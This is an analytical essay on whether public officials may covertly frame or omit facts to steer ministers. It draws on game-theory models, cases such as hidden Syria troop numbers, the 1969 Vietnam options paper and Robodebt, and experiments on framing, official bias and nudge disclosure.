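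Still, the minister gains nothing from the evaluation. He decides correctly in 70 cases, adopting 30 programmes that work and rejecting 40 that don't, but he would also have been right 70 times if he had rejected all 100 without any evaluation. The official gets the whole benefit of the research without telling him anything false. Publishing the design would not help the minister, since he already knows it. He needs a say in the design, or someone with no stake in the result to choose it.

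Secrecy about the evaluation's design would make things worse. If the minister wrongly believed that the evaluation was always right, the official could design one that every programme passed. The minister would then adopt all 100, including the 70 that don't work. Because he knows the design, he adopts at most 30 that don't work.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers what happens when a reader can't tell whether someone has tampered with an official report. In the example above, suppose the minister thinks there is a one in five chance that someone changes any failing result to a pass. He would then expect 68 passes, of which only 30 (44%) work, so he would reject every programme. To regain his trust, the official would have to make the evaluation stricter. An adviser who benefits from openly designed evidence therefore has a self-interested reason to want safeguards against secret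 changes.

The lenient design also requires the official to know the minister very well. If he needs a 60% chance, not 50%, he will reject every programme that passes, and she will get nothing. Robertson makes a similar point about a prosecutor facing a judge who particularly dislikes convicting the innocent. The prosecutor can exploit the design fully only if he knows exactly how strong that dislike is. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops the assumption that the persuader knows what the decision-maker believes at the start. A careful official who was unsure of the minister's threshold or starting beliefs would probably let fewer bad programmes pass, to leave herself a margin.

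### Choosing whom to ask

A minister who expects officials to steer him can also change his advisers. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a loyal adviser, a better-informed expert with a larger bias, or both. The state is again a number between 0 and 1. The leader and the expert each have one yes-or-no clue, and the chance of a yes equals the state. The loyal adviser's clue is less reliable.

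Asking both may not be best for the leader, because a second adviser can make the first less honest. Suppose the expert wants a decision 0.11 higher than the leader does, and his clue is "no". If he is the only adviser, falsely reporting "yes" would raise the leader's decision by 0.25, from 0.11 below the expert's ideal to 0.14 above it, so he tells the truth. If the leader also listens to an equally well-informed second adviser, each report counts for less. The same lie would then raise the decision by only 0.2, to 0.09 above the expert's ideal, so he lies.

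As the expert's bias grows, the leader's best choice of advisers can therefore change more than once. At first, she consults both. Past a certain point, she drops the loyal adviser, because this keeps the expert honest. If the bias grows further, the expert won't be honest even on his own, so she dismisses him and brings the loyal adviser back. Migrow and colleagues connect this to Barack Obama's decision to keep Robert Gates, George W. Bush's defence secretary, for his experience. The example illustrates the model but is a weak test of it, since presidents have many other reasons for their appointments and rarely rely on one adviser.

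In other models, second opinions are more helpful. Migrow and colleagues cite work by Battaglini in which perfectly informed experts reveal everything, despite their biases, if the policy has several dimensions. They also suspect that competition for reputation would make advisers more honest, because a leader could check their reports against each other. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* finds that extra advisers can leave the decision-maker worse off when disclosing checkable information is costly, but not when hiding or falsifying it is. A minister who wants to benefit from a second adviser should therefore make it easy to disclose information and costly to conceal it.

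Denisenko and colleagues conclude that a leader may do better with a less able adviser. In their model, the adviser prefers policy to stay close to the status quo. She can withhold what she finds but can't falsify it, and she gets a reward for telling the leader something informative. The leader changes policy more in response to an adviser he considers competent, so a very competent adviser who finds a reason for a big change has more to fear from reporting it and is more likely to keep quiet.

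Their formulas can show how large the effect is. Precision measures how reliable the adviser's finding is, and it is higher for more able advisers. The table covers an adviser who wants no change and whose reward for speaking is small (0.1 in the model's units).

| Adviser's precision | How often she reports | Reduction in the leader's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 52% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 35% | 1.1% |
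| 4 | 28% | 0.9% |

The least able of these advisers helps the leader most, but none of them helps much. If the reward for reporting is ten times as large, the most able adviser reduces the leader's loss by about 21% and the least able by about 17%. A leader in this position would gain far more by rewarding reports of unwelcome news than by looking for a less able adviser. The less able adviser's advantage also depends on the adviser favouring the status quo. When she only wants every decision to be somewhat higher, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, a more able adviser reveals more.

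Denisenko and colleagues find that a rule requiring an adviser to disclose everything works if she already has the information, and helps most if she is competent. But if she can choose whether to investigate, a sufficiently competent adviser may decide not to, and the leader then learns less than he would have without the rule. In Pei's model, the rule makes no difference because the adviser already avoids learning anything she would hide. A disclosure rule for officials would probably work better if somebody else decided what they had to investigate.

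### What the models leave out

Most of these results assume that the policymaker knows what the adviser wants, or at least how likely she is to want it, and draws the right conclusions from everything she says. Real ministers may be more trusting or more suspicious than that, which experiments on officials could test. The models also explain little about some of the official's techniques. A perfectly rational reader learns the same thing from being told that rejecting a policy "costs 40 lives" as from being told that adopting it "saves 40 lives", so the choice of wording would not influence him. Any effect it has on a real minister comes from a kind of mistake that these models exclude.

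The models also measure losses without considering motives or the public. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the official's bias, *b*, is 0.05 whether she wants the extra spending to save lives or because her brother builds roundabouts. The model defines a good decision as the one the policymaker would make if he knew the facts, and it leaves out the public. If an angry minister wants to fire on a peaceful crowd and poor advice stops him, the model counts that as a loss.

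The models also don't treat deception as a separate wrong. In the equilibrium with three messages, the official doesn't really deceive the minister, because both understand "high" to mean anything above €47 million, though the minister gets less information than he would like. Covert framing depends on the minister expecting more candour than he gets. Breakey's and Applbaum's accounts differ on whether a minister who has learned to expect omissions can still complain about them, and calculating equilibrium losses could not settle that question.

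An official who judges her acts only by their results faces a further problem. Most of the loss comes from ministers' distrust of officials in general, and her own note may add very little to that distrust. The models estimate the loss that the general practice would cause, but not how much of it she should count against her own note.

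## Documented cases of advisers who steered their principals

In the models, the policymaker knows roughly what the adviser wants, but in a real government he may not find out until years later, if at all, from an interview, a declassified file or an official inquiry. Of the four cases below, only Syria and Robodebt offer good evidence that an adviser knowingly kept policymakers uninformed. The story about the Vietnam paper is only partly confirmed, and the Cuban advice may have been an honest mistake.

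### Troop numbers in Syria

In December 2018 President Trump ordered American troops out of Syria, claiming victory over Islamic State. His defence secretary, Jim Mattis, resigned, and so did Brett McGurk, the envoy to the coalition fighting the group. James Jeffrey, already Trump's envoy for Syria, took over McGurk's job. In 2016 Jeffrey had signed an open letter that called Trump erratic. He thought the troops should stay, because they were denying territory to Russia and the Syrian government and stopping Islamic State from regrouping.

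Trump agreed to leave a small force in Syria, ordered a withdrawal again in October 2019, and again changed his mind. Jeffrey, interviewed as he retired in 2020 for Defense One's *Outgoing Syria Envoy Admits Hiding US Troop Numbers; Praises Trump’s Mideast Record*, said that each time Trump wanted to leave, his side came up with "five better arguments for why we needed to stay" and won. But he also said that they were always playing "shell games" to avoid making clear to "our leadership" how many troops were there. Trump had initially agreed to leave about 200. Jeffrey said the real number was "a lot more than" that, and unnamed officials put it at about 900.

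Trump's officials persuaded him to keep some troops in Syria with arguments he could have rejected. Their shell games hid the number of troops from him, which let them keep more there than he had agreed to. A president who wrongly believes he has only 200 soldiers in a war zone will misjudge how many soldiers could die there and how much of his policy his officials have carried out.

Jeffrey's story is hard to square with the defense that the shell games were needed because open argument was bound to fail. His side argued openly with a president he considered impulsive and won twice. It may well have won only because the force looked small, and Trump may well have refused to leave 900 troops. If so, Trump never agreed to the policy that his officials carried out, and Jeffrey does not say that anyone asked him to.

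Jeffrey's phrase "our leadership" could mean Trump himself or the senior people around him. Jeffrey also doesn't say whether his team gave a false figure, gave a true but misleading one, or avoided the subject. Trump's order was lawful, though, so Jeffrey did not have the excuse available to an official whose minister is about to commit a crime.

Jeffrey considers the result a success. He believes the troops helped produce a stalemate, which he saw as about the best anyone could hope for in Syria, and he advised the incoming Biden administration to preserve it. Many people agreed with him that a complete withdrawal was a mistake, including members of Trump's own administration, who saw it as abandoning the Kurdish-led forces that had done most of the fighting. Their objection doesn't establish whether 900 troops achieved something that 200 could not, and Jeffrey offers no evidence on that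 question in his interview.

The adviser spoke after Trump had lost the election, so Americans who had voted for Trump because he promised to end such wars learned only after the vote that his officials had kept more troops in this war than he had announced.

### The Vietnam options paper of 1969

*Kissinger in the White House* (Landau, 1971) reported that Richard Nixon, who became president in January 1969, dreaded being handed a single recommendation that his departments had already agreed on. He wanted to choose between options. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, designed a system to provide them through the National Security Council (NSC), where the president meets his senior foreign policy and defence officials.

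Kissinger's proposal for this system, dated 27 December 1968, is among the declassified records in *Organization and Management of U.S. Foreign Policy, 1969–1972*. In it, he promised the president "all the realistic alternatives" and the costs and benefits of each. He also warned against a common form of option rigging, in which officials present the one course they want alongside extreme alternatives that serve as straw men.

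According to Landau, Kissinger then broke his own rule by striking "immediate withdrawal" from the paper on Vietnam before it reached the NSC. This left Kissinger's plan, a gradual handover of the fighting to the South Vietnamese, as the most moderate choice. Landau concluded that Kissinger had "unilaterally made a crucial policy choice", but did not name a source for his account of the deletion.

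The records in *Vietnam, January 1969–July 1970* confirm part of this story. The paper offered four outcomes to aim for, from full control of South Vietnam by the Saigon government to a division of the country between the two sides. It offered three military strategies:

- escalate the war, or threaten to
- continue at the current level
- withdraw a substantial number of troops over two years, down to a level that the United States could sustain

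Immediate withdrawal is not on the list. The records do not show whether an earlier draft included it or, if so, who took it out. Several people had the chance, including Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, and his colleague Fred Iklé. Ellsberg wrote the first draft for Kissinger, and Iklé was to prepare the final one.

The word "unilaterally" is harder to defend. On 24 January, Kissinger reminded Nixon that he had seen the paper in Florida and approved it for distribution. Kissinger said that the NSC staff had written it without consulting the departments, called it an "initial cut", and suggested replacing it with a new paper that the staff and the departments would write together. At the NSC meeting the next day, he said that many topics were missing. One would not expect this from someone passing off a rigged list as complete. But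 the missing topics he named were the worldwide and domestic implications of the war, and he did not mention a missing option.

Nixon hardly needed the paper to know that American troops could leave. At the same meeting, an official from the Paris peace talks told him that North Vietnam would probably insist on withdrawal. Nixon asked everyone to treat the war as a new problem, but he also wanted about six months of strong military action and thought the best course was to "hang on". If Kissinger left withdrawal out because he knew that Nixon would reject it, the paper reflected Nixon's views more than it influenced them. In that case, the secretaries of state and defence had more reason to complain than Nixon did, because they received a list of options that he had already approved.

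Whatever Kissinger had done to the earlier paper, he advocated openly in *Vietnam Papers*, a memo to Nixon from about the spring of 1969. He opposed a complete withdrawal on American terms alone. He argued that the troops were America's main asset because North Vietnam could not control the South until they left, and that its leaders would have no reason to negotiate if they thought the United States was running out of time. He recommended private talks on a withdrawal by both sides, and an announcement in June that 75,000 Americans would leave that year. He also set out opposing views on how to influence the Soviet Union, said which one he shared, and attached memos from the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

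As Landau points out, Kissinger was supposed to describe every option fairly and then advise the president privately on which to choose. These roles were hard to keep separate. In Pielke's terms, he was both an honest broker and an issue advocate. A review group was meant to check that papers for the NSC included all the relevant alternatives, but Kissinger chaired it, as he himself had proposed.

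At Ellsberg's suggestion, Kissinger sent the departments a long list of questions about the Vietnam War. Officials usually agreed on an answer before the president saw it, so Ellsberg proposed asking each agency the same questions separately, with a short deadline that left little time to coordinate. Landau reports that many estimates suddenly became more honest, and that the military command gave up its claim that it could win by wearing the enemy down. Bringing the rest of the population under the Saigon government's control would take 8.3 years by the optimists' figures and 13.4 by the pessimists'. Landau thinks the exercise was also meant to keep the departments busy while Nixon and Kissinger made policy without them.

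Nixon therefore received very unwelcome facts. Ross, in *Secret Viet Study for Nixon Stirs Furor*, a newspaper report on the leaked answers, says Nixon's top advisers agreed that South Vietnam could not hold out against the North unless a large American force stayed indefinitely. Their assessment makes the missing option more important. If the advisers were right, a slow withdrawal risked ending in the same defeat as a fast one, only later and after more deaths. Anyone who saw the two options side by side would probably have asked what the extra years were supposed to achieve.

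When a colleague suggested that a complete list of options should at least mention nuclear weapons, Ellsberg refused to work on any paper that treated them as worth considering. None of the drafts mentioned them, so Nixon could not tell from the drafts that anyone had ruled the option out. Ellsberg had also taken the job partly to make sure that the case against escalation got a fuller hearing than military officers would give it.

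If Landau's account of Kissinger is right, he and Ellsberg each decided what the president should think about, and each had a motive he could defend. Most people will think better of Ellsberg's omission, with good reason, since a nuclear attack would have been an atrocity. A sentence naming the dropped options would have corrected either omission.

American combat troops stayed in Vietnam until 1973, and the North captured Saigon in 1975. Given what Nixon said at the January meeting, a fourth military strategy on the list would probably not have changed his decision, but it might have helped the secretaries of state and defence argue with him.

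### The Air Force and the missiles in Cuba

In October 1962 President Kennedy had to decide what to do about Soviet missiles in Cuba. Blom-Hansen, Baekgaard and Serritzlew (2021), in *How bureaucrats shape political decisions*, retell the story from Graham Allison's 1971 study of the crisis. Kennedy preferred a "surgical" air strike that would hit the missiles and little else. The Air Force told him this was impossible and any strike would have to be massive. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead, and the Soviet Union backed down. Civilian experts later found that a surgical strike would have been realistic.

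The advice clearly influenced Kennedy, but that alone doesn't make it covert framing. Blom-Hansen and colleagues report an error and don't claim that anyone in the Air Force knew about it. The motive can't be inferred from the result either, because events would have looked the same whether the generals exaggerated to get a massive attack and failed, exaggerated to prevent any attack and succeeded, or simply misjudged what their aircraft could do.

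The case shows that a good result can follow false advice, but it doesn't prove that the advice did good, because no one knows how a surgical strike would have ended. A strike might have removed the missiles with few deaths, or started a war.

The good result also depended on how Kennedy reacted. Another president, told that a small strike was impossible, might have ordered a large one. An adviser who knowingly told a president that his only military option was a massive attack would have been taking a terrible risk, and the blockade's success would not make that risk sensible. If consequences are what matter, we should judge an adviser by the results she could reasonably expect when she spoke.

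Allison commented that Kennedy had learned the lesson of the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba, less well than he supposed. That lesson, "Never rely on experts", seems too strong, because other experts found the mistake. Kennedy would have done better to have someone outside the Air Force check the estimate before he decided, much as Kissinger later asked several agencies the same questions about Vietnam.

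### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government wanted to save money by recovering welfare overpayments. Its cabinet approved a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year. A woman might earn A$26,000 in six months of work and claim benefits while unemployed for the other six. Averaging would make it look as though she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when she was on benefits, so the scheme could charge her for a debt she did not owe.

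Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned that the law didn't allow this, but the proposal that went to cabinet indicated that no new legislation was needed.

An Australian Royal Commission, which can compel witnesses and documents, reported on the scheme in 2023. It found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet, had let it mislead his colleagues. He had heard a few weeks earlier that the plan would need a change in the law, and he didn't ask why that warning had disappeared. The commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department responsible for welfare payments, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent, knowing that Morrison wanted the scheme and that it could not save the promised money without averaging. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

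The Australian government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. It stopped relying on income averaging in late 2019 and later agreed to refund what people had paid. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct.

The Robodebt commission described an official who stayed silent about a legal problem in a plan that her minister wanted. Saving public money can be a good aim, but the commission did not describe her as having weighed the scheme's benefits against its illegality and concluded that Australians would be better off. Her motive does not seem to have been the public good, so the case is poor evidence about well-meant deception.

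The Robodebt case shows how hard it would be to permit omissions only when the adviser means well. The official who hid the late buses wanted to change her minister's mind, whereas the silence about Robodebt helped a minister get what he already wanted. But the other members of cabinet received a proposal with the main objection missing, as they might have from a well-meaning official, and they could not have told from reading it why the objection was left out.

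### What known cases can show

Jeffrey's experience is enough to refute the claim that open argument never works on an impulsive leader. But no collection of known cases can show how often covert framing happens or how often it turns out well, because people learn about successes and failures in different ways.

An adviser whose plan worked without being discovered has little reason to disclose it. Blom-Hansen and colleagues note that people tend to underreport conduct that others disapprove of, so officials may hide their use of information to influence policy. Those who do talk about it are often proud of the result, as Jeffrey was, or want to explain themselves, as Fauci did about masks. Inquiries usually follow disasters, and Australia would not have held a Royal Commission into a misleading cabinet paper if the scheme had been lawful and popular.

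Documented cases can give a distorted picture of how often covert framing works. Suppose that advisers covertly frame 1,000 decisions and half of them turn out well. In interviews, retired advisers boast of 2% of the 500 successes and admit to none of the failures, so someone who read only those interviews would think covert framing always worked. Journalists and inquiries expose 10% of the 500 failures and none of the successes. The public then hears about 10 successes and 50 failures, so covert framing appears to fail five times out of six, although it fails only half the time.

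Even a complete list of cases would not settle whether covert framing did any good, because nobody can know what would have happened without it. Jeffrey compares the stalemate in Syria with the collapse he expected if the troops left. He may be right, but he can't check, and he has an obvious interest in the answer. Any assessment should also count harm that is almost impossible to trace, such as a later president distrusting an accurate report on troop numbers because of what Jeffrey said.

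It can be hard to tell whether an adviser influenced a decision at all. Blom-Hansen and colleagues point out that officials may supply the information they expect the politicians they serve to like. Nixon's list of options left out immediate withdrawal, but he probably would have rejected it anyway. Morrison wanted the savings before anyone gave him a proposal without the legal warning. In both cases the omission favored the eventual decision, so an observer could easily conclude that the adviser had steered the policymaker when the adviser had merely followed him.

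## Experiments on officials, disclosure and well-meant deception

Known cases rarely show whether a note changed a decision. Researchers can test this in an experiment by randomly giving similar people different versions of the same note and comparing their choices. Several teams have run such experiments with officials and politicians. But research on what happens when people learn that somebody is steering them has relied almost entirely on students and members of the public as participants.

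### Whether officials steer, and whether it works

Blom-Hansen and colleagues reason that officials can steer politicians through policy information only if they are willing to do so, politicians rely on what officials tell them, and the way officials present information affects politicians' preferences. The researchers tested each condition with a survey experiment of politicians and bureaucrats from five political systems and found evidence for all three.

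Since officials may not admit to steering, the researchers measured their willingness to do it with a list experiment. They randomly gave some officials a list of harmless statements and others the same list with one sensitive statement added. Each official reported only how many statements she agreed with, so an answer of "three", for example, didn't reveal whether she agreed with the sensitive one. To use invented numbers, if officials agree with an average of 2.0 statements when the list has four harmless ones, and 2.6 when it also has the sensitive one, the difference of 0.6 implies that about 60% of officials agree with the sensitive statement.

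This protection fails for an official who agrees with every statement on the longer list. The method also can't identify which officials are willing to steer, so nobody can check whether they do it at work.

Blom-Hansen and colleagues conclude that bureaucrats are generally willing to use policy information to influence political decisions. An official who writes "I recommend the lower limit because it would save 40 lives" does this too, and she has done nothing wrong. The result makes it hard to believe that officials merely pass on facts, but it doesn't show how many of them would hide their purpose or leave out the late buses.

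Banuri, Dercon and Gauri write in *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019) that policy professionals are often adept at finding sympathetic peer reviewers, setting agendas that steer meetings, burying doubtful assumptions in footnotes and picking the evaluations that suit a project. They offer no data on how common this is, but they were well placed to see it. Gauri worked at the World Bank, and Dercon had been chief economist at the UK's Department for International Development.

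To test whether politicians rely on officials, Blom-Hansen and colleagues used a decision board, a web page on which politicians choose pieces of information from different sources. The researchers could see how much the politicians used information from bureaucrats without asking the politicians themselves, who may not want to look dependent on their staff. The researchers acknowledge that the board is somewhat artificial. A real minister usually has his official's note in front of him and has to make an effort to find anything else, so he may well rely on officials more than the board suggests.

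The third condition is that presentation matters. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos tested this in detail in *What policymakers want* (2026). In November 2025, they showed 1,713 US local government employees and elected officials tables comparing two invented programmes on 15 points, such as cost, sample size and political support. They varied each point at random and asked which programme, if either, the participants would recommend.

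In the version about housing, 6% of low-income tenants in an imaginary city were losing their homes each year, and the standard deviation across similar cities was 3 percentage points. A programme with a large effect might cut evictions by half a standard deviation, which is 1.5 percentage points, or 25% of the starting rate. All three descriptions are true, and the instructions gave the numbers needed to convert between them. Yet across the experiment, participants were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the table showed the effect as a percentage change than when it used percentage points or standard deviations.

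This supports Schroeder's advice to report risks in absolute terms, since the relative figure clearly influences people by itself. But Spohn and colleagues also described costs in several ways, including the total, the cost per person and the dollars saved for each dollar spent, and found little difference. An official who split a budget four ways to make it look smaller might therefore have less effect than she hoped.

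The participants paid little attention to how good the evidence was. They were 28 points more likely to recommend a programme when it had a large effect than when it had none. Evidence from a randomised experiment rather than a focus group raised that likelihood by only 2.2 points, a difference that could easily be chance. Raising the sample from 20 people to 5,000 added 3.2 points. Participants even rated a study as more trustworthy when it reported a large effect, although nothing else about it had changed.

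Honest caveats may therefore not protect policymakers. In the rewritten note on the speed limit, the official told the minister that confidence in the estimate was low because only one town had tried the limit. Many readers would probably remember the 40 lives and give the caveat little weight. The official should still include it, but informing the minister may also require explaining what it means for his decision.

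These results come mainly from people who write recommendations, and only 2.5% of the participants held elected office. Spohn and colleagues emailed 227,721 employees and 0.7% replied, so the sample may differ a lot from local government as a whole. The sample contained over four times as many Democrats as Republicans. Choosing between imaginary programmes in a table is easier and less consequential than spending a real budget.

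Spohn and colleagues also compared what officials want to know with what researchers publish. They had an AI model, GPT-4o, code almost 16,000 research documents, a method they warn may be noisy or biased. Fewer than 12% of the documents mentioned political context, about 30% gave costs and fewer than 2% reported a replication. Yet a favourable political context made participants 8.9 points more likely to recommend a programme than an unfavourable one. A minister who wants to know whether councils will accept a policy often can't find the answer in the study, so he has to ask his official, who can steer him most freely on the questions where he is least able to check her answer.

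However, politicians' existing views can affect how they interpret what they read. *Motivated reasoning and policy information* tested whether Danish local politicians and members of the public would evaluate information about public and private providers of schools and elder care differently if they had to justify their evaluations. Politicians resisted such attempts to reduce bias more than the public did. This gives some support to the official's fear that her minister will misuse the facts about buses. It also makes her plan less reliable, since a minister whose politics affect how he interprets evidence may not draw the conclusion she intended.

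### Whether advisers are better judges

The official's defence begins with the claim that she knows better than the minister. Banuri and colleagues tested how well people in her position interpret evidence by surveying 2,053 World Bank staff and 825 DfID staff of professional grade. The response rates were 43% and 72%, which are high for research on officials.

In one experiment, the staff had to choose between two treatments for a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. Half the staff read that the first treatment would save 4,000 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 12,000 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The others read that 8,000 people would die under the first treatment, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 12,000 would. Among those who read about saving people, 22% chose the risky second treatment,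 compared with 65% of those who read about deaths.

The experiment adapts one that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, in which the participants were college students and the corresponding figures were 28% and 78%. The wording therefore swayed professionals who advise governments about as much as it had swayed students.

The two versions were not exactly equivalent, because the one about saving people didn't say that everyone else would die. A reader could take "4,000 people will be saved" to mean at least 4,000, and sensibly prefer the safe treatment for that reason. Banuri and colleagues think any ambiguity would have pushed people towards the risky treatment instead, which would make the true effect of wording even larger. The 43-point gap is too big for ambiguity alone to explain.

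A second experiment tested whether staff could read a simple table of results. Some staff read that the numbers came from a trial of a skin cream, and others that they came from a study of the minimum wage. The numbers were the same:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Took the action | 223 | 75 |
| Did not take the action | 107 | 21 |

Of those who took the action, 223 out of 298 (75%) had a good outcome, compared with 107 out of 128 (84%) of those who did not. The action looks successful at first glance because 223 is the largest number in the table. For other participants, the researchers swapped the column labels, which made the action look bad when it was good.

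Sixty-five percent of the staff read the table correctly when it was about skin cream, but only 45 percent did when it was about the minimum wage, which is worse than guessing. Staff with economics degrees were about 7 points more accurate than otherwise similar colleagues, but they lost as much accuracy as everyone else when the subject became political. Working on poverty didn't improve accuracy, even though the minimum wage question was about the incomes of the poor.

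Political views also made a difference to how staff read the minimum wage data. Banuri and colleagues asked them to place themselves on a scale from 1, for making incomes more equal, to 10, for larger income differences as an incentive. When the data showed that a higher minimum wage reduced the incomes of the poor, staff at 1 were 6.3 percentage points less likely to read it correctly than staff in the middle. When the data showed the opposite, staff at 10 were 7.2 percentage points less likely to do so. Politics had no detectable effect on how staff read the skin cream data.

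Those gaps are much smaller than the 20-point difference between the two subjects, so ideology may not explain the whole difference. One question also described local governments and businesses, while the other described patients with a rash. A reader could find the first harder to follow without having any opinion about wages. The link between political views and mistakes is better evidence of bias, because it compares people who read the same question.

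An official who has spent twenty years on road safety should find this worrying. Her views could mislead her when she judges that the late buses don't matter, and her training may not protect her. If she dismisses evidence against a lower limit a little too easily each time, her errors will consistently favour a lower limit and add up across many notes.

The 45% should not be used in the earlier calculation as the share of decisions an official gets right, because the researchers chose numbers that would mislead anyone who took a shortcut, paid nobody for a correct answer and tested people individually. In his slides on the project, *From Biased Bureaucrats to Mindful Mandarins*, Dercon (2016) stressed that the results "don't mean that organizations are biased". A department can have one person check another's figures before it sends out a note.

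The researchers also did not compare the staff with ministers. An official who reads evidence badly may still read it better than the politician she works for, particularly if the Danish results hold elsewhere. But she is no longer entitled to assume that she does without a record that someone else has checked.

Banuri and colleagues also tested whether discussion helps. At an annual retreat for DfID economists, 81 participants answered both questions alone in the morning, and in the afternoon 39 pairs discussed the same questions and answered again. Accuracy in reading the table rose by about 12%, but discussion didn't reduce the effect of wording on the disease question.

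The researchers attribute the difference to the kind of problem. The table has a right answer, which one person can point out and the other will recognise. The disease question is a matter of preference, so there may be no right answer to point out. They also concede that people might have done better with the table because they saw it twice.

Both members of each pair had read the same version, so neither could tell the other that "4,000 saved" could also be "8,000 dead". This may be another reason for the failure on wording, since a pair with one version each might have noticed. If so, an official who wants to catch her own framing would gain little from showing her draft to a colleague in the same office. She could do better by asking someone to write the note from the bus company's side, an exercise similar to the mock adversarial arguments that Banuri and colleagues suggest for major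 decisions.

They also mention research on professional basketball referees, who favoured players of their own race. After the media reported a study of their decisions, the researchers found no such bias. Referees make thousands of recorded calls, so any bias is easy to measure. Nobody keeps comparable records of what officials leave out of their notes, but the example suggests that people can correct a bias once somebody has measured it.

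### What secrecy adds

The official also believes her framing would fail if she disclosed it. The most relevant experiments concern nudges, especially defaults, the options that take effect unless a person picks another. Philosophers and a House of Lords committee had suggested that telling people about a nudge might weaken it, perhaps because people resist when they feel someone is threatening their freedom to choose.

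In *Warning* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested this with an imaginary advance directive, a form recording the medical care a person wants if they become too ill to speak. The participants were alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the *New York Times*, with an average age of about 50. The paper gives their number as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another. The form covered five treatments, including feeding tubes and ventilators. The researchers had already ticked the answers that would prolong life on some people's forms and the answers that would put comfort first on others'.

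Half of each group learned about the defaults before filling in the form. The other half learned afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked. The table gives the share of answers that put comfort first, averaged over the five treatments:

| | Comfort ticked in advance | Prolonging life ticked in advance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, not yet told | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
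| First form, told beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Second form, told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

Loewenstein and colleagues stress that the default still worked when people knew about it. This was true on average, but when the five treatments were analysed separately, the effect was statistically significant only for dialysis. One could equally stress that the gap shrank by about two-fifths. The researchers say only that disclosure "may have weakened" the default, which seems appropriately cautious.

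Suppose that openness reduces an official's success rate by about as much as it reduced the default's effect here, around 7 points. In the earlier calculation, covert framing persuaded the minister 70% of the time and open argument 40%. If she could use the same framing openly and still persuade him 63% of the time, secrecy would add only 2.8 to the value of her advice, instead of 12. With a 10% chance of discovery, secrecy would stop being worthwhile once the loss from exposure exceeded 28, instead of 120. A medical form is a poor guide to the exact number for a minister, but the comparison shows how much her defence depends on openness making her less persuasive.

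These people had learned that someone had filled in their answers at random, and they could change their minds on a clean second form, but most of the default's effect remained. The researchers suspect that the first form led people to think about the choice in a way that made the default seem reasonable. If an official deceives a minister in an emergency, he may not return to the view he would have reached without her, even if she tells him afterwards.

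In most later experiments, disclosing a nudge did little to weaken its effect. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which people could give real money to reduce carbon emissions, with a default that encouraged larger gifts. They told some participants that the default might influence them, others what it was for, and others both. None of these disclosures significantly changed the default's effect, although in a working-paper version the researchers called the findings on disclosing its influence "somewhat inconclusive". They found no sign that people who resent pressure reacted differently.

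*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications and found that, if anything, people were slightly more likely to do what a nudge encouraged when they knew about it. Similarly, *Transparent by choice* reports that people complied more with online defaults when the organisation that set them volunteered the reason. This evidence covers a narrow range of situations. *Fear of the Light*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis, noted that only two of its studies took place outside a laboratory or an online survey, and that defaults were over-represented.

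Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviews much of the same research and doubts that it settles the matter. Many participants don't understand the disclosure. In several experiments, only about half or fewer could pick the correct description of it from a short list. Others notice the nudge without being told, as in one study where 71% of students spotted an undisclosed default. If the "open" and "secret" groups know much the same things, it isn't surprising that they behave alike.

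The disclosure can also persuade people by itself. Michaelsen describes an experiment in which the message explaining a default had an effect even without the default, and apparently a larger one than the default itself. People may respond to the explanation because it gives them a reason, or because they like an organisation that is candid with them. This is encouraging for an official, since explaining why she put the deaths first is a form of open advocacy. But it doesn't show what happens when someone merely becomes aware of a frame.

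In some experiments, however, disclosure did weaken the nudge. In one, the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50% when they knew about the default. In another, people furnishing an imaginary apartment chose fewer luxury extras when they knew about the default, but no fewer environmentally friendly ones. In a third, a nudge towards a risky lottery was less effective when people were told about the nudge.

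The last two results suggest that people may go along with an open nudge when they approve of its aim and resist when they do not, though two experiments are too few to establish this. If this is right, an official who is open about her framing would lose little influence over a minister who shares her priorities, but more over one who has other priorities, such as buses. She is tempted to be secretive only with the second minister, so experiments in which most participants already approve of the goal would understate how much secrecy helps her.

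These findings also complicate the test of covertness proposed earlier, which counts a framing as covert if knowing the truth about it would make people less likely to choose the option it favours. A default that works just as well when people know about it isn't covert by this test, so its designer has no need to hide it. But she can't conclude that it doesn't interfere with their judgment. If people who know about a default still follow it without thinking, they have the information needed to object but understand the choice no better. Disclosure answers the complaint that the official hid her purpose, but a minister who wants to decide well also needs to see the other version of the figures.

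None of these experiments involved leaving out a fact. Someone who sees a form with the boxes already ticked can read every option, and the disclosure explains only how the form may influence her. An official can tell her minister that she chose the loss wording because she finds it more vivid, and the wording may still work. But if she tells him what she left out about the buses, she loses the benefit of leaving it out. The evidence that disclosure does little to weaken an effect therefore applies to wording, order and defaults, and doesn't suggest that selective omission would still work if disclosed.

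### When people find out afterwards

Much of the case against well-meant deception depends on what happens when the policymaker discovers it. The nudge experiments are a mild version of this situation, because the defaults were often meant to support a good cause, such as charity or the environment, and participants sometimes learned about them only after choosing.

According to Michaelsen, two experiments found that people thought worse of whoever had set up a default nudge when they learned about it afterward. In other experiments, telling people in advance did not lower their opinion. Timing therefore seems to matter, because people who learn about the nudge only after choosing find out that someone kept it from them when they could have taken it into account.

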